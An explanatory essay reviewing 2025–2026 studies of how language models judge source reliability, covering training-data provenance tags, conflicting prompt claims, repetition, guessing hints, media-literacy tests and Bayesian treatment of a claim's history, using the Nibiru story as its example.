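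When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than on the ordinary questions. But the model did even better on aliases whose definitions had a third tag, which first appeared in the second stage. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did have an advantage when they combined the two stages into one. On this test, the two-stage experiment is better evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than that it learned to favour the reliable one.

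The model seems to have done this without keeping a readable record of the source. When it answered a question about an alias, linear probes could identify the tag that had come with the definition only if the alias came before the tag in that definition. A web address at the top of a page comes before the claims, as the tags came before the aliases in the main experiment. Training could therefore make a model discount ZetaTalk's claims even if a linear probe could not identify ZetaTalk as their source from the model's activations for those claims.

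Discounting made the model less accurate here, because it learned less from definitions with the unreliable tag, and all the new definitions were correct by the test's standard. Discounting would help only if definitions with that tag continued to be unreliable.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted correctness. The model ignored the tags when they were right 50 percent of the time. When they were right 95 percent of the time, it internalised wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training data included questions and answers showing which definitions were correct.

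"Reliable" in these experiments means only that a source agrees with the other training texts. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories could therefore teach a model to rely on the wrong sources. If believers' pages about hidden planets outnumbered astronomers' pages, a model might learn more from ZetaTalk than from NASA. The persona hypothesis, that models group sources by what they tend to assert, has the same weakness.

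Nobody appears to have reproduced the effect with ordinary web text. Models trained with real web addresses respond to them, but those experiments did not test whether the models learned less from unreliable sites.

### Conflicting claims in a prompt

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting facts. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or event, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model chose between the two values, A and B, first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. For each pair, the researchers computed

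preference = p(A | tables with sources) − p(A | tables without sources)

Overall, the models preferred government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed the models' ranking of the sources. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, presented in three ways. The results table shows how much each version changed the models' preference on average.

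| Presentation of the social media claim | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, each naming a different user | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, both naming the same user | 30.0 points |

One user repeating a claim adds no evidence, though a second user who agrees with the first could. Yet the models responded strongly to repeated text, and only slightly to a second user when the text appeared once. In both versions with a repeated table, all 13 models preferred the social media claim to the government's. This is a serious weakness when judging a claim as widely copied as Nibiru.

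An instruction to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the models, to minimise

loss = 0.2 · KL(old(U) ‖ new(U)) + 0.8 · KL(old(U) ‖ new(R))

Here U is a prompt without repetition, R is the same prompt with one table repeated, and "old" and "new" are the answer probabilities before and after fine-tuning. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both terms train the model to answer as it originally answered U. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when a government source conflicted with social media. But the repeated tables were exact copies, while most retellings of the Nibiru story use different words. The researchers don't know whether the method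 would work in more realistic settings.

Misleading text in a prompt can also override facts that a model otherwise recalls reliably. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8 percent.

### Hints from a source that only guesses

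In the experiments with tables, the models had to infer how reliable each source was. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, stated the reliability in the prompt. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint that a certain source thought one option was right. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the hinted option is correct, the source names it with probability r. If another option is correct, the source names the hinted one with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing one probability by the other shows how much the hint should change the log-odds of that option:

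shift = ln( 3r / (1 − r) )

At r = 25 percent, the source is only guessing and the shift should be zero. Below that, the model should move away from the hint. But Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved towards the hint, even when the prompt stated that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased the shift by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

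Other descriptions of the source had a similar result. A hint from "my dog" raised the log-odds of the hinted option by at least 2 on average, which would take it from 50 to 88 percent. A hint from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised them by about 0.44, enough to take an option from 50 to 61 percent. The models moved away from an option when told that a professor thought it was wrong, so they could use negative information when it was stated as a denial, but not when it was given as a low accuracy rate. These models have only a few billion weights each, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

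### Misjudging a source or ignoring a good judgement

A model may rely on a poor source because it misjudges the source or because it fails to use a correct judgement. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found clear examples of the second problem with *The SMeL Test*, a test of media literacy. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan and fan fiction. They presented each document with a web address and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models used information from fan fiction anyway.

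| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose between Britannica and fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Write a factual summary from both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

In the second task, any response that doesn't give Britannica's answer counts as an error. When asked, all the models could identify the better source. In a version with real news articles, Gemini declined to say which of two colours Colin Powell's shirt was, though it wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the other. When writing summaries, Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was unreliable and then used the fan fiction anyway.

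Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, and current models may do better still. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign governments. AI summaries in search results did less well but still pushed back most of the time. The chatbots might have recognised the stories as false without considering who had spread them.

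Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, asks a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. It then tells the model that a certain news outlet gives another number, and asks again. The outlet's number is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The researchers chose 132 real outlets and took their reliability from a score that combines several sets of expert ratings. They defined

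source discernment = rank correlation between |first answer − second answer| and reliability

Across 13 models, including GPT-5, the correlation between an outlet's reliability and how much the models changed their answers was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 1 is perfect. The sizes of the changes also depend on the units of each question, which could hide a relationship. Comparing outlets within the same question avoids this problem, and there the models made the larger change for the more reliable outlet only 51 to 52 percent of the time. The size of the change correlated slightly more with an outlet's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03).

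Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each outlet before answering again. The models judged the outlets moderately well, with ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the expert ratings. How much they changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the expert ones. The models therefore misjudged outlets to some extent and also failed to apply their judgements consistently. The 0.46 may be too high, because the models appear to have seen each outlet's claim when rating it, and an implausible number could have lowered both the rating and the change.

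Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at using a source's reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against what it has learned, but that judging an outlet requires specific information that training may not supply.

These results don't show that the models would have been more accurate if they had used the ratings. The researchers assigned numbers to outlets regardless of reliability, so a reputable outlet was no more likely to be right than a disreputable one. The conflicting facts in Schuster and colleagues' study were invented and equally plausible. Both experiments measure whether models follow reputation. How much that would improve their answers depends on how often the more reputable source is right about the claims people ask about.

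### Judging the evidence instead

A model could ignore a source's reputation and examine its evidence instead. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in how models do this. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a figure, such as how many customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics. In one case, it reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent from 2,400 customers. An ordinary interval for a sample of that size would be about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times the width of the reported one.

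They measured the source's influence as

influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's estimate and c is the average of the others. A value of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 that it followed the source. Adding impossible statistics to a description of the source's method raised its influence by about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did.

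Yet when the models reviewed the claim by itself, each identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time, though some of the other impossible statistics were much harder to spot. In the conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in its written reasoning only 15.4 percent of the time, and in 65 percent of those cases it still endorsed the source.

The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that it made the models more sceptical in general, because most of the models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. Their results are somewhat more encouraging than that, because the gap between the source's influence with valid statistics and with impossible ones widened for all six models. For Opus, the source's influence fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible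 and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Qwen and OLMo, however, came to rely more on both kinds of statistics.

Probes on two open models gave a matching result. When a claim appeared alone, probes could detect from the activations whether its statistics were valid, and those fitted to one subject usually worked on another. In the conversation, the same kind of probe performed close to chance, although a probe for whether the source described a suitable method still worked. Provenance studies could face a similar problem, since a probe might find a claim's source when the claim appears alone but not in the longer prompts where a model would need it.

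### When a claim's history is evidence

The case for using source information is strongest when a model can't check a claim directly. It could, for example, keep the model from counting copies as independent evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a claim being true are 1 to 1,000, and that each site is twice as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. Ten sites that reached the claim independently would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the claim slightly more likely to be true than false. If nine of them had copied the tenth, the odds would only double, to a probability of about 0.2 percent.

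A model could also discount a claim that circulated on only one forum in one year. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × p(confined | true) / p(confined | false)

where "confined" means that nobody made the claim elsewhere or at another time. The result depends on how many other people would have noticed if the claim were true. A planet approaching the Earth would become easier to observe every year, and astronomers everywhere would report it. If the chance of their all missing it is 0.1 percent, and false claims of this kind stay on one forum half the time, the odds fall by a factor of 500. Now suppose workers on a factory's forum say that their employer is hiding a chemical leak. Few other people could know, so a true claim might stay on the forum 40 percent of the time, and the odds would fall by only a fifth.

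A rule that discounted every obscure claim equally would therefore discount the workers' warning as much as the hidden planet claim. A model would also need good evidence that a claim was really confined, because a widespread claim can look confined in the training text if developers removed duplicates or filtered out some sites.

### Objections to discounting by source

Reputable communities are sometimes wrong, as most geologists were about continental drift, and a model that relied heavily on their reputation would have made the same mistake. Schuster and colleagues point out that organisations can lobby or capture institutions, and that marginalised people can be more credible about their own situation than official sources are. The experiment with tags that were right 95 percent of the time shows that a model can follow a source's track record even when the training data contradicts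 it.

Part of the answer is to limit how much a source's bad reputation counts against its claims. A source that is equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false provides no information about it, so its support should leave the claim's probability unchanged rather than lower it. If ZetaTalk published a photograph of a comet and its coordinates, a model should still give weight to the coordinates, which anyone with a telescope can check. This requires a model to examine evidence separately from its source, which the models in Pradhan and Goley's study often failed to do.

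Forgery is a more practical problem because anyone can put a respected name on a page. The SMeL Test shows that this works, since GPT-4o wrote all of the test's "Britannica" articles and the models usually preferred them to fan fiction. Imitating a scientific style may work too, as the impossible statistics did. A system that downloads a page can record the address itself instead of relying on a label in the text. But a genuine address doesn't identify who wrote a comment on the page, or stop somebody from building a site's reputation with years of accurate articles and then using it to spread a falsehood.

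Rating sources also involves political judgements, because raters have to decide which errors count and how serious they are. A model used by millions of people would apply those decisions without most users noticing. The ratings in Learn2Discern combine several sets that broadly agree, which makes the score less dependent on any one rater but can't remove a bias that the raters share.

Rating sources by topic would answer some of these objections. A site could have a good record on local politics and a bad one on astronomy, and raters could judge it on claims whose truth later became clear. Ashkinaze and colleagues agree that a source's credibility may depend on the claim, but note that no such ratings exist on a large scale. Topic ratings would also need a lot of data. If a source was right about 18 of 20 checked claims, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 70 and 97 percent. Dividing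 those 20 claims among ten topics would leave two for each.

Models can at least apply a person's track record to some subjects and not others. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models the river-level forecasting records of two people in a fictional village. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated explanations for local events from 0 to 100. When the better forecaster endorsed a natural explanation, such as goat pens as the cause of a fever, five of the models rated it 18 to 30 points higher than when the worse forecaster did. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was less than 6 points. Part of this gap is explained by the models already having very little confidence in spirits, but the gap persisted in four of the five models when the prompt described a world where spirits exist.

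A model can also go wrong by judging a source on how well it fits the subject. In another experiment, Guan had the models rate meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People had found the physicist more credible, but the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. The models may have been matching the speaker to the vocabulary. A model that did this with Nibiru could treat a woman who says she hears from extraterrestrials as an authority on them.

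A chatbot could show the user where a claim came from instead of acting on that information itself. If asked about Nibiru, it could say that the story began on Lieder's website and that her prediction for May 2003 failed. The user could then judge the claim and correct any mistakes in the history. This would make the chatbot's reasons visible, but the chatbot would still have to choose which parts of the history to mention. It would also need an accurate record. Models trained to cite documents from memory often cite the wrong one, so searching for the sources would be safer.

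Showing users the history may also not be enough. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans who use chatbots, and most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Most also said they would trust a model less if it didn't. A chatbot could give its own estimate and state how much of it rests on the source, so that a user who disagrees about the source can discount the estimate.
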